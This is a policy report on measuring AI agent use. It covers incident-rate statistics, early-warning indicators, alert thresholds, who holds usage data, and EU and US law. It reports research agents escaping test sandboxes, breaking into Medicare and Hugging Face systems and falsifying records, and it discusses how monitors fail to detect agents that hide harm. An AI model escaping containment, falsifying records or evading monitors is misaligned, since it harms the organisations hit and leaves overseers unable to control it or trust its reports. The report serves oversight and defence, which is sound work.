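A company can use its incident rate as a warning if it can tell a real increase from an ordinary bad month. Suppose its long-run baseline is 20 moderate incidents per million sessions. In a month with 1.5 million sessions, it should expect 30 incidents. If incidents are independent, it would see 40 or more by chance about 5% of the time, so a threshold of 40 would cause a false alarm roughly every two years. It would see 45 or more only about 0.6% of the time, so a threshold of 45 would cause one about every 13 years, but the company would take longer to notice a small increase.

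Incidents from agents often cluster, as they did in AISI's test, so in practice the company needs to set higher thresholds or count each cluster once. It also needs to keep its definitions and detection methods consistent. If it installs a better monitor, recorded incidents may suddenly double, and it can't use the old baseline until it has run both monitors side by side for a while.

The company should track serious incidents separately, since a thousand harmless mistakes would otherwise hide five dangerous ones. But people disagree about which incidents are serious. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing scales also measure different things. METR grades cases by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, while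 IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a scale for loss of control. People would probably agree more on classes based on facts anyone can check, such as money lost or hours of interruption, but those classes would miss an attempt that failed by luck.

Statistical tests can also estimate when the level of a series changed. Abraham and colleagues tried this on reports of deepfakes after adjusting for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software. They found a lasting increase from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. This is encouraging, but they identified the increase in hindsight, using data up to September 2025. Their test also found five changes in California's collision reports, but only two of those in the media-based series. They conclude that experts who know how the technology is being used must interpret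 such results, and that applying a formula to incident counts is not enough.

These methods work only when there are enough incidents to count. Suppose severe incidents happen once in ten million sessions, and the company still has 1.5 million sessions a month. It should expect 1.8 severe incidents a year. If it sees four in a year, the rate may have doubled, but even if the rate hadn't changed, it would see four or more in about 11% of years. It could take many years to be confident that the rate had doubled, and the company would replace its models several times before then.

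The record may give no warning of catastrophes. As with OpenClaw, a clean record so far is compatible with many catastrophes once use has grown. A new model could also have an ability that no earlier model had, which would make the old record poor evidence about the new model. And agents that are better at causing serious harm may also be better at concealing it. If severe events became three times as common while the share detected fell from 90% to 20%, the recorded rate would fall by a third.

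## Which deployment indicators would warn that a risk is near?

Getting a warning before an incident happens requires tracking the conditions that make one possible, such as how many agents can spend money without approval, because the incident rate rises only after something has gone wrong.

Since the Cold War, intelligence analysts have listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then looked for it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI. It distinguishes an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. Its seven indicators mostly describe how models behave, and include deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission.

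By February 2026, there was evidence of all seven warning signs in experiments or real use. The list therefore can't show whether serious harm is a month or ten years away. To help with timing, an indicator needs to be a quantity that can rise or fall.

### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator moves early enough for somebody to act:

usable warning = lead time − reporting delay − response time

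Suppose the number of agents with access to payment accounts rises six months before fraud does. If payment companies publish that number two months late and banks need three months to add a confirmation step, the banks have a month to spare. If the banks need five months, the warning comes a month too late, even though it is accurate.

The indicator must also be measurable now, and it should be hard to game. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that developers could improve an agent's scores without fixing the underlying faults. Similarly, a company could keep a promise to limit every run to under an hour by splitting an overnight job into ten shorter runs.

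Finally, a change in the indicator should change somebody's decision. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. That helps forecasters estimate exposure, but a hospital would not change its security because of it.

### What researchers have proposed

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses three ways to see more of what agents do: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. If the agents that posted on DseWiki had carried identifiers, the moderator could have known in early June whom to contact. Logs give no warning unless someone reads them. Anthropic had records of its January break-in for about seven months before it found the case.

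Few AI agents identify themselves well to websites. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information. Seven published stable details that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Criminals can leave identifiers off, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* acknowledges that determined adversaries can get around most such methods.

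The index could serve as an indicator if its researchers repeated it often enough. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, and no documented way to stop four of the agents, though an undocumented one may exist. But the index excludes agents that companies use only internally, so it would have missed the ones that caused the trouble in the summer of 2026.

Another proposal is to read an agent's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores the program that runs the model on its possible impact and on how much oversight it allows. This avoids the expense and danger of running the agent. However, it would miss risks outside that code, such as the powerful access token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file.

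Stein recommends watching the tools that developers publish, because they can appear months before mainstream products offer the same access. The UK government's financial authorities have already taken part in a trial that tracked payment tools this way.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI developers' own use of AI. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by helping people check. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If agents make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in the agents' work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

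The Singapore Consensus notes that researchers still need to develop and rigorously measure even basic metrics of this kind. OpenAI has published one relevant figure. By mid-August, its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*).

### Ten candidates

| Indicator | What it measures | Risk | Who holds the data | Latest public value | Main flaw |
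|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unsupervised runs | Length of turn that only one in a thousand exceeds | Accidents, loss of oversight | Makers of agent products | Baumann and colleagues: 55 minutes in Claude Code | Faster models and parallel agents do more in less time |
| Auto-approve share | Sessions in which nobody confirms each action | Accidents, loss of oversight | Makers of agent products | Anthropic: 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all prompts bypassed, June 2026 | A change in default settings can move it overnight |
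| Action-tool share | Share of tool downloads that let agents change something | Accidents, misuse | Public software libraries | Stein: 65%, February 2026 | Counts downloads, not use |
| Irreversible actions | Actions nobody can undo at reasonable cost | Accidents | Model providers, and services that receive the commands | *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*: 0.8% of tool calls | A steady share can hide a fast-growing number |
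| Payment or administrator rights | Agents able to move money or control a system | Accidents, misuse | IT departments, payment companies | No count of agents. Stein: 1,578 public servers with payment tools, February 2026 | Owners lose track of what old credentials allow |
| Internal use before release | Time between staff's first use of a model and its release | Loss of oversight | AI developers | No regular figure, but a few cases suggest one to seven months | "Internal use" can mean five people or a whole company |
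| Agents per human supervisor | Agent work for each day of human work | Loss of oversight | Employers | Jungco: 3.1 at OpenAI, August 2026 | Measures workload, not whether anyone checks it |
| Time from incident to discovery | Delay before anyone notices | All three | Developers and victims | Three days to about seven months in the 2026 cases | Leaves out incidents nobody has found |
| Open-weight lag | Delay before downloadable models match closed ones | Misuse | Anyone able to run the tests | Epoch AI: six to seven months in cyber-security, October 2026 | Passing a test is easier than a real break-in |
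| Incident rate | Incidents divided by exposure | All three | Mostly developers | OpenAI: at most one moderate alert per 10,000 internal coding runs, March 2026 | Moves late, and falls if detection gets worse |

The two most familiar indicators, long runs and auto-approval, are among the weakest. As *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out, a faster model can finish the same work in a shorter turn, so turn length can fall while people delegate just as much work. Auto-approval is also a weak sign of danger unless one knows what the agent can access.

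### The strongest indicator for each risk

For misuse, the indicator is the open-weight lag in cyber-security, which is the time open-weight models take to match the hacking abilities of closed ones. Defenders can add this lag to the date when a closed model gains a new hacking ability to get a deadline for repairs. Outsiders can measure the lag, and gaming it would mostly lead defenders to make repairs early, because training an open model to do well on the tests makes the lag look shorter than it is.

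Anyone tracking the lag should also watch for free attack programs that spread quickly, because a downloadable model is not yet easy to use in an attack. Attacks rose only after ARTEX made existing models easy to use.

For accidents, the best indicator is the number of agents that can do something irreversible without approval, which combines several rows of the table. Suppose a company runs 400 agents, of which 120 can delete live data. Thirty of those can do so without approval, and eight of the 30 work on services where deletions can't be undone. The company should watch those eight, whatever happens to its average auto-approve rate.

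This number rises before an accident happens, because an agent must have access before it can misuse it. Companies can also act on it, for example by adding a way to undo actions or removing a credential. Chan and colleagues rank lists of agents' permissions among the easiest oversight metrics for companies to start with. But a company has to search for credentials and test what they can do, because the credentials' owners may not know, as happened at PocketOS.

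Time to discovery is the most informative indicator for loss of oversight, but it comes late if a company waits for real incidents. Planting incidents solves much of that problem. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's own research and sees whether its normal checks catch the subversion. If staff don't know when the test will happen, they can't easily prepare for it, and the company learns its detection time before anyone gets hurt. The result still applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

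A rise in agent work per supervisor can warn even earlier. If a researcher spends two hours a day reviewing and runs 3.1 agent-workdays, each agent-workday gets about 39 minutes of review. At ten, each would get 12 minutes. Good automated checks could make up for some of the lost attention, so a company should run its planted tests more often as agent work per supervisor rises.

Spending is a rougher measure of the same thing, but accountants already record it. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. If computing prices fall, spending will grow more slowly than the amount of work agents do.

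Outsiders can also look at public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Fewer comments could mean better code, so this is only a hint that human attention isn't keeping up with the output.

### What had moved before the summer intrusions?

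Several indicators had risen by May 2026, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the later break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face. Action tools had grown as a share of downloads, and people were giving coding agents more freedom. Neither trend covered the research agents that carried out the break-ins.

Internal use was more relevant, and OpenAI's token counts were rising fast. The increase could have justified closer monitoring, but it couldn't have shown which agents would escape. Outsiders also had no regularly updated count to follow.

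The open-weight lag gave no warning because the developers were using their own models. The incident rate also gave no warning, and it could have given false reassurance, because a careless reader could have taken OpenAI's March report of no severe alerts in its coding runs to apply to all its agents.

The most useful missing number was how many training and test runs could reach the internet unmonitored, and even Anthropic didn't know its own figure. A company could look for unsealed sandboxes by having an agent in each type try to contact a harmless outside server that the company owns.

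Near misses gave the clearest warning, but they were known only inside OpenAI. Agents had broken through the package service about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company had signs of danger in time to act, but the people who saw them didn't connect them.

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of CISA proposed in August a council that would read scattered warning signals together, work out the most dangerous plausible explanation, and recommend what to do if it were true. The council would also record the evidence against each scenario, which matters because people asked for a frightening explanation can usually find one.

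### What had moved before the autumn attacks?

The indicators did better in this case. The accounts Anthropic banned had been getting riskier up to March, and the Five Eyes alliance issued its warning in June. ARTEX appeared in July, and criminals were using it by August.

The open-weight lag did not predict when the rise would happen. By that measure, the risk should have arrived earlier, because many attackers succeeded with older models that anyone could already download. Run lengths and approval rates gave no warning either, because those data don't include attackers who run their own models.

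Nobody was counting how many attackers used agents, and nobody published a count of ARTEX installations until November. A search of the internet in August might have detected the spread at least two months earlier, but analysts would still have had to guess how many installations belonged to professional testers.

### The danger of choosing indicators afterwards

ARTEX is easy to pick out now because the attacks followed. Suppose developers release 50 free attack programs in a year and one of them leads to a surge in attacks. An analyst who has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous one and wrongly flags 10% of the others would raise about five false alarms that year, and fewer than one alarm in six would be real.

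OpenAI's staff faced a similar problem. The monitor on the company's internal coding agents had produced nearly seven moderate alerts a day, many from deliberate tests. Staff were wrong to let the hacking test continue after the 27 June alert, but treating every such alert as an emergency would have stopped a lot of harmless work.

The fairest way to judge an indicator is to publish it before the events, with a threshold and an expected lead time, and then count the hits and false alarms. None of the indicators in the table has passed such a test. Two episodes in 2026 are too few to show that any of them works, and the second involved a kind of program that may not appear again.

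### What level should trigger which action?

Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its research-automation metrics would trigger limits. Part of the reason is that a precise line may miss the danger. In a survey they cite of 25 AI researchers, one objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the broad risk that worries people.

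With several risk levels, the exact placement of each threshold matters less. The University of California, Berkeley's risk guidance for agents recommends several tiers below the level of unacceptable risk, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) maps that guidance to indicators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly links three severity classes to proportionate responses.

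The levels must be clearly defined, though. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, while the definition of level 4 lists widespread incidents, several indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Their institute later rated the summer's incidents at level 2. Yet the Hugging Face attack involved unauthorised access, falsified records and real harm, so someone who didn't require every part of the level 4 definition could have rated it at that level.

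The following levels are examples of what a company could adopt, and it should revise them as evidence comes in:

| Indicator | Investigate | Restrict | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that can act irreversibly without approval | The number rises unexpectedly | An agent has such access without a named owner: remove the access | An agent uses the access against its owner's wishes: suspend similar agents |
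| Time to find a planted break-in | Over an hour | Over a day: start no new runs with internet access | Nobody finds it: halt all such runs |
| Review time per agent-workday | Under 30 minutes | Under 10 minutes: add no more agents | Staff can't explain the work: pause it |
| Open-weight lag | A closed model gains a relevant ability: begin repairs | Half the lag has passed: isolate systems still unrepaired | An open model matches it: disconnect critical systems that remain exposed |

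The one-hour level is strict because some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours. A company that took a day to notice such an attack would be investigating after the damage was done. The review times have weaker support, because no study has established how many minutes a reviewer needs to check an agent's work.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether people understand that work. Independent auditors would question the staff responsible for a piece of research, who couldn't use AI to answer. If the staff failed, work on that piece would stop until they fixed the problem, and repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything. If one piece in ten would fail, auditing 22 chosen at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and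 150 hours of staff time. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if the pilot found no failures, they couldn't tell whether staff understood their work or the questions were poor.

### Paying for false alarms

A company should tolerate more false alarms when the response is cheap. If a response costs C and would prevent a loss of B, it is worth making when the probability of that loss, p, satisfies

p > C ÷ B

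If cutting research agents off from the internet for a day costs $50,000 and would prevent a $10 million break-in, the company should do it whenever the probability of a break-in is above 0.5%. Near that threshold, most of these shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. A two-week pause in training that costs $200 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss is justified only if the probability of that loss is above 20%, so a company shouldn't use the same threshold for both. When outsiders would bear most of the loss, as Hugging Face did, the company has to count their losses too.

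False alarms also make people less careful. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many harmless requests, and security staff may react to alerts the same way. A company can reduce that effect by making the first response automatic and easy to reverse, and by asking people to judge only the remaining cases.

Some thresholds would be harmful even if staff followed them perfectly. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this can slow the work without making it safer. Anthropic, which published the paper, sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its experiment with dangerous commands supports the point. A limit on how long a planted break-in may go unnoticed lets companies choose whatever supervision works.

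### Would capability tests give an earlier warning?

Capability tests should in principle give the first warning, because a model must be able to cause a harm before anyone can deploy it to do so. They can also give warning before anyone is hurt, whereas some deployment data accumulate only as people take risks. The strongest misuse indicator in the table is itself a comparison of capability tests.

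An early warning can be correct for a long time without showing when the harm will happen. By September 2025, spies were using Claude to break into companies, about four months before the first known accidental break-in and ten months before the attack on Hugging Face. A warning based on capability would have been in effect that whole time, but it could not have shown when a developer would leave a sandbox connected or fail to watch what its agents were doing.

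Tests before release can also come too late. The agent that entered Medicare's statistics service, for example, was running on an internal model. For models in training, the number of runs with internet access can give an earlier warning than a release test, because agents in those runs are already acting in the world.

Each kind of evidence covers a different condition for a live risk. Capability tests show what models can do, and the open-weight lag shows who can get them. Permission lists show what agents can reach. Incident and misuse reports give evidence of errors and motives, planted break-ins test supervision, and counts of irreversible actions measure volume. If only the capability tests signal a warning, people can still prevent the harm by acting on the other conditions.

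Monitoring should continue even when the indicators are low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges loss-of-control scenarios weakly plausible on current evidence, but tells policymakers to treat this as a baseline for monitoring, not an upper limit on the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the timing of loss of control unusually ambiguous and warns that managing it could require substantial preparation.

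If a new model suddenly gains a dangerous ability, deployment data may look normal until someone uses that ability. So if the first case of a harm could be catastrophic, a test showing that the model has the ability should be enough to trigger restrictions on access. Deployment data are more useful for deciding when to tighten or relax those restrictions than for deciding whether to impose them before anyone is harmed.

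## Who can see how agents are used, and who should?

Private companies own most of the data on how people use agents, and each sees only part of it. Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent buys a ticket for the wrong week. The model's developer sees the command to pay, the maker of the travel app sees whether the traveller pressed "approve", and the card network sees a payment to an airline. None of them can tell from its own records that an agent bought the wrong ticket without approval.

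| Who holds data | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Text going into and out of the model, and whole sessions in their own products | What a customer's software did with the model's command |
| Software companies that build agents | Sessions, permissions and approvals in their own product | The same person's agents in other products |
| Cloud companies | How many requests each customer sends and how much computing it uses | What the work is for |
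| Organisations that deploy agents | Accounts, credentials and damage | Agents that staff installed on their own |
| Payment networks | Amounts, merchants and disputes | Whether a person or an agent typed in the card number |
| Tool registries | Which tools exist and how often people download them | Whether an agent ever uses them |

Even a model's developer doesn't see all the use of its model. Amazon has said that its Bedrock service, which hosts several companies' models, doesn't pass customers' prompts to those companies. But marketplaces can see use across several developers' models. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to many different models, and Stein cites a study of it in which programming made up 58% of the tokens.

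The organisations that deploy agents could often learn the most, because they can match an agent's actions to the resulting damage. But only a fifth of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did. In August 2026, Anthropic gave its business customers an automated way to retrieve full transcripts of Claude Code sessions on their developers' machines. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, points out that these logs can't confirm whether anyone properly granted the agent its access. At PocketOS, such a log would have shown the agent using the token, but not that the token's owner thought the token could only manage web domains.

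### Sessions nobody can join, and models nobody can watch

Thousands of agents may share one customer's account on a developer's API, and several agents may work on one job. The developer can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, as is the case with Anthropic's API data.

This makes it impossible to calculate some incident rates. Suppose a developer records a million tool calls and 50 serious incidents, each in a different session. If the average session has 10 calls, there were 100,000 sessions, and one in 2,000 had a serious incident. If the average session has 200 calls, there were 5,000 sessions, and the rate was one in 100.

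Customers could fix much of this by attaching the same random number to every request in a session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* calls for industry-wide research on ways to link requests while protecting privacy. But a session number would not expose attackers who leave it out, and it would expose those who divide their work among several developers' models only if the developers compared records.

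Nobody collects usage data when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine. If the machine is rented, the cloud company knows how much computing the customer used, but not necessarily which model ran or why. Download counts don't show how much people use a model. Internet scans and victims' records can reveal some of this use, but they miss many careful attackers. Any total for agent use is therefore a minimum, and the uncounted use probably includes a disproportionate share of misuse.

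### How a company can study conversations without reading them

Much of the public evidence about agent use comes from developers' voluntary releases. Anthropic relies on privacy-preserving analysis, in which a model reads the conversations and staff see only summaries and totals. It described the basic method in 2024 under the name Clio:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user set, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
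2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups descriptions with similar numbers.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

An analyst using privacy-preserving analysis might learn that 3% of sessions involved fixing payment software, but would not see any of that software. Anthropic has used this method on a large scale, studying the Claude Code sessions of about 235,000 people in its research on expertise.

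The drawback is that staff can't open a customer's conversation to check whether the model described it correctly. For the February study, Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could. The rule on small groups can also hide a lot of activity. Suppose the system drops any group with fewer than 50 customers, and the 30 customers in one group each run 1,000 dangerous sessions a day. The published results would leave out all 30,000 of those daily sessions. An independent auditor could examine the discarded groups and keep the customers' information confidential.

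Outsiders also depend on the company to choose the questions and to keep publishing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges that its data exist because Anthropic chose to build the tools to collect them. A rival that chose not to collect such data would appear to have no problems.

### What outsiders can find without permission

Public tool registries, which the UK trial used to track payment tools, are useful because nobody has to ask a developer for access. If a financial regulator sees a new payment tool spreading, it could ask banks whether they have noticed unusual transactions before many customers are using the tool. Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few language models, and suggests also monitoring which agent tools those organisations use.

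Registries can also show roughly where people use agents. Stein traced about half of tool use to the United States, 20% to Western Europe and 5% to China. These figures are based on the internet addresses of people downloading from PyPI. They probably understate China's share because PyPI mainly serves Western programmers.

Independent researchers found the OpenAI agents' messages because the agents had left them on public wikis. This kind of research is a valuable check on companies' own accounts, but it can't reveal a break-in whose only traces are in private logs. Researchers can also ask users to donate their records, as Baumann and colleagues did, although people who volunteer may behave differently from those who don't.

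In Europe, researchers have stronger rights to study social media than to study agents. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but the AI Act gives them no comparable right to data from AI developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an independent expert who works inside a developer for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. They could examine training runs, staff use and incident records, which a study of customers would not include. METR's staff at Anthropic are the clearest current example. But outsiders still have to trust the evaluators' judgement when a company withholds the evidence, as happened with the examples that worried METR's reviewers.

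The EU is still working out what such access should include. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. The Commission asks whether evaluators should see internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records, what they may publish, and how long a company may delay publication. It also asks whether reports should state what a company redacted and whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Requiring these statements would take little effort and would let readers judge how far to trust a reassuring report.

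### What the law requires

European and American laws mostly require incident reports. Of the arrangements below, only the EU's gives a regulator a clear legal way to obtain a developer's usage data.

| Arrangement in December 2026 | What developers must provide | Does it yield usage data? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious-incident reports, plus information and model access on request | It can, but for the Commission rather than the public |
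| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Not routinely |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | Incident reports and published safety plans | Not routinely |
| US federal government | Mostly voluntary testing and cooperation | Only if a developer agrees |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary access for AISI | Only if a developer agrees |

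In the EU, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, evaluate their models, protect them against intruders and report serious incidents. Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

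A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission can inspect a model. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, shows that the Commission's access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

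These strong powers let the Commission examine a model, but it would probably have to make a separate request for records of how people used it. The Commission must protect trade secrets in the documents it obtains, but it can publish confidential material if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week to object.

The Commission may also have trouble finding suitable experts. When it appoints one, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could count against the people who know these companies' systems best. The Commission can also draw on a panel of 60 outside experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its members can send alerts about serious risks to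 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If those 40 people each read 50 transcripts every working day, they would need about 2,000 years to read a billion, and OpenAI's review of its own runs covered billions. A regulator this small needs reliable totals and well-chosen samples far more than it needs every record.

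California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company can comply without disclosing how many agents its staff run or how many of those agents can reach the internet.

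California's definition of an incident leaves out much of what happened in the summer. Three of its four categories involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, since some of the agents falsified their records. The agent's entry into the Medicare service probably would not.

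New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. After amendments, the act closely resembles California's law, so its main contribution is faster reporting. The incident-reporting rules in New York, California and the EU do not require a developer to notify the organisation whose system its agent entered. OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia shows why such a requirement matters.

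At the US federal level, developers mostly cooperate voluntarily. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for dangers such as loss of control. Britain's AISI also relies on developers' cooperation. British financial regulators can demand information from the banks and payment firms they supervise. That information could show what agents do with money even if no AI developer shares its data.

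### Does European law cover an escape from testing?

The Commission first used its powers after the summer intrusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The questions about monitoring could bring the Commission real usage data, or only a description of how each company monitors use.

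The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, whether the agents had reached any organisations based in the EU. On 6 December, it was still assessing their replies and had announced no investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that a request for information is not a public finding, so the public may learn little from this stage.

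The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies at all. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

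Two good arguments support the Commission. The first is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents acted on real systems. However, the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial outside a laboratory, which doesn't fit an accidental escape well. The second, stronger argument is that the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

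That argument is stronger when a company is testing a model it already sells than when it is testing an experimental model that no customer has used. If the exemption applies, the Commission could demand data about ordinary customers but would have little right to ask about the training runs that caused most of the trouble in 2026. An amendment could close this gap by exempting research only while it stays inside the developer's own systems.

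### Proposals for mandatory access, and the charge of regulatory capture

The AI company Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would require developers of the most capable models to test them, bring in external evaluators and disclose risks and incidents. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the requirements include producing a risk report at least every six months and reporting serious security incidents within 15 days. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

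In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily, and that a White House accord recommends similar steps on evaluators for the whole industry.

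The response was mostly cool, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Axios, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) supports this suspicion on commercial grounds, arguing that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company can't afford to lose its place in a market with few competitors.

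In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a reason to have rules that the leading companies didn't write, in contrast to Sacks's objection, which is a reason to worry about giving those companies rules that hurt their rivals.

The charge is plausible for some of these proposals. An evaluator who costs $1 million a year is a small expense for Anthropic but a serious one for a start-up. But a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, so legislators should judge each requirement by its effects. California's law reduces the burden on small companies by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a duty to report totals had a similar threshold, it would do little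 to protect the leading companies from competition, and it would expose their conduct more than anyone else's.

The details of a proposal matter more than a general promise of openness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes measurement methods, thresholds or who would do the assessments. If Congress passed such a plan quickly, states could lose their power to demand incident reports before a replacement existed. Anthropic's proposal would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

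### A minimal data set

Regulators could answer most questions about agents without collecting anyone's conversations. Large developers could report the following totals to a regulator every month:

- Activity: sessions, tool calls and agent-hours, with separate figures for customers, staff, and training and test runs.
- Approval: how many sessions had human approval, an automated reviewer or neither.
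- Irreversible actions: how many payments, permanent deletions, outgoing messages and similar actions agents took, and how many of these nobody approved.
- Containment: how many training and test runs could reach the internet, and how many of those had live monitoring.
- Incidents: how many there were at each level of severity, when each began, when the company found it and when it told the people affected.
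- Detection: what share of activity the company monitored, how many planted incidents it caught, and any changes in its methods.

Makers of widely used agent products would report the usage they can see. Payment networks could report the number of purchases by identifiable agents and the share that customers dispute. Companies that host open-weight models could report how much people use those models on their services, although private use would remain invisible.

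Privacy is a weak objection to most of these totals, because they contain no text from users. A very small total can still identify a user, such as the only hospital in a region that uses a particular agent, so regulators should combine small groups before publishing. Investigators would sometimes need transcripts, but they could request them for a specific incident.

A better objection is that publication could reveal trade secrets. Staff agent-hours, for example, could show rivals how quickly a company is automating its research. The regulator could publish those figures in broad ranges or after a delay. It should not delay containment or incident figures in the same way, since others may need them to protect themselves.

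For security reasons, detailed logs are better left with the companies. A central collection of transcripts would contain passwords, private code and medical details from thousands of organisations, and would be an obvious target for thieves. Among containment figures, a public total of unmonitored runs is fairly safe, but a list of systems that lack monitoring would help attackers.

The regulator would still need to check that companies count honestly. An auditor could randomly select 300 sessions that a company says contained no irreversible action. If all 300 labels were correct, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. A million such sessions could still contain nearly 10,000 errors, so the auditor should take much larger samples where agents can move money or reach critical systems.

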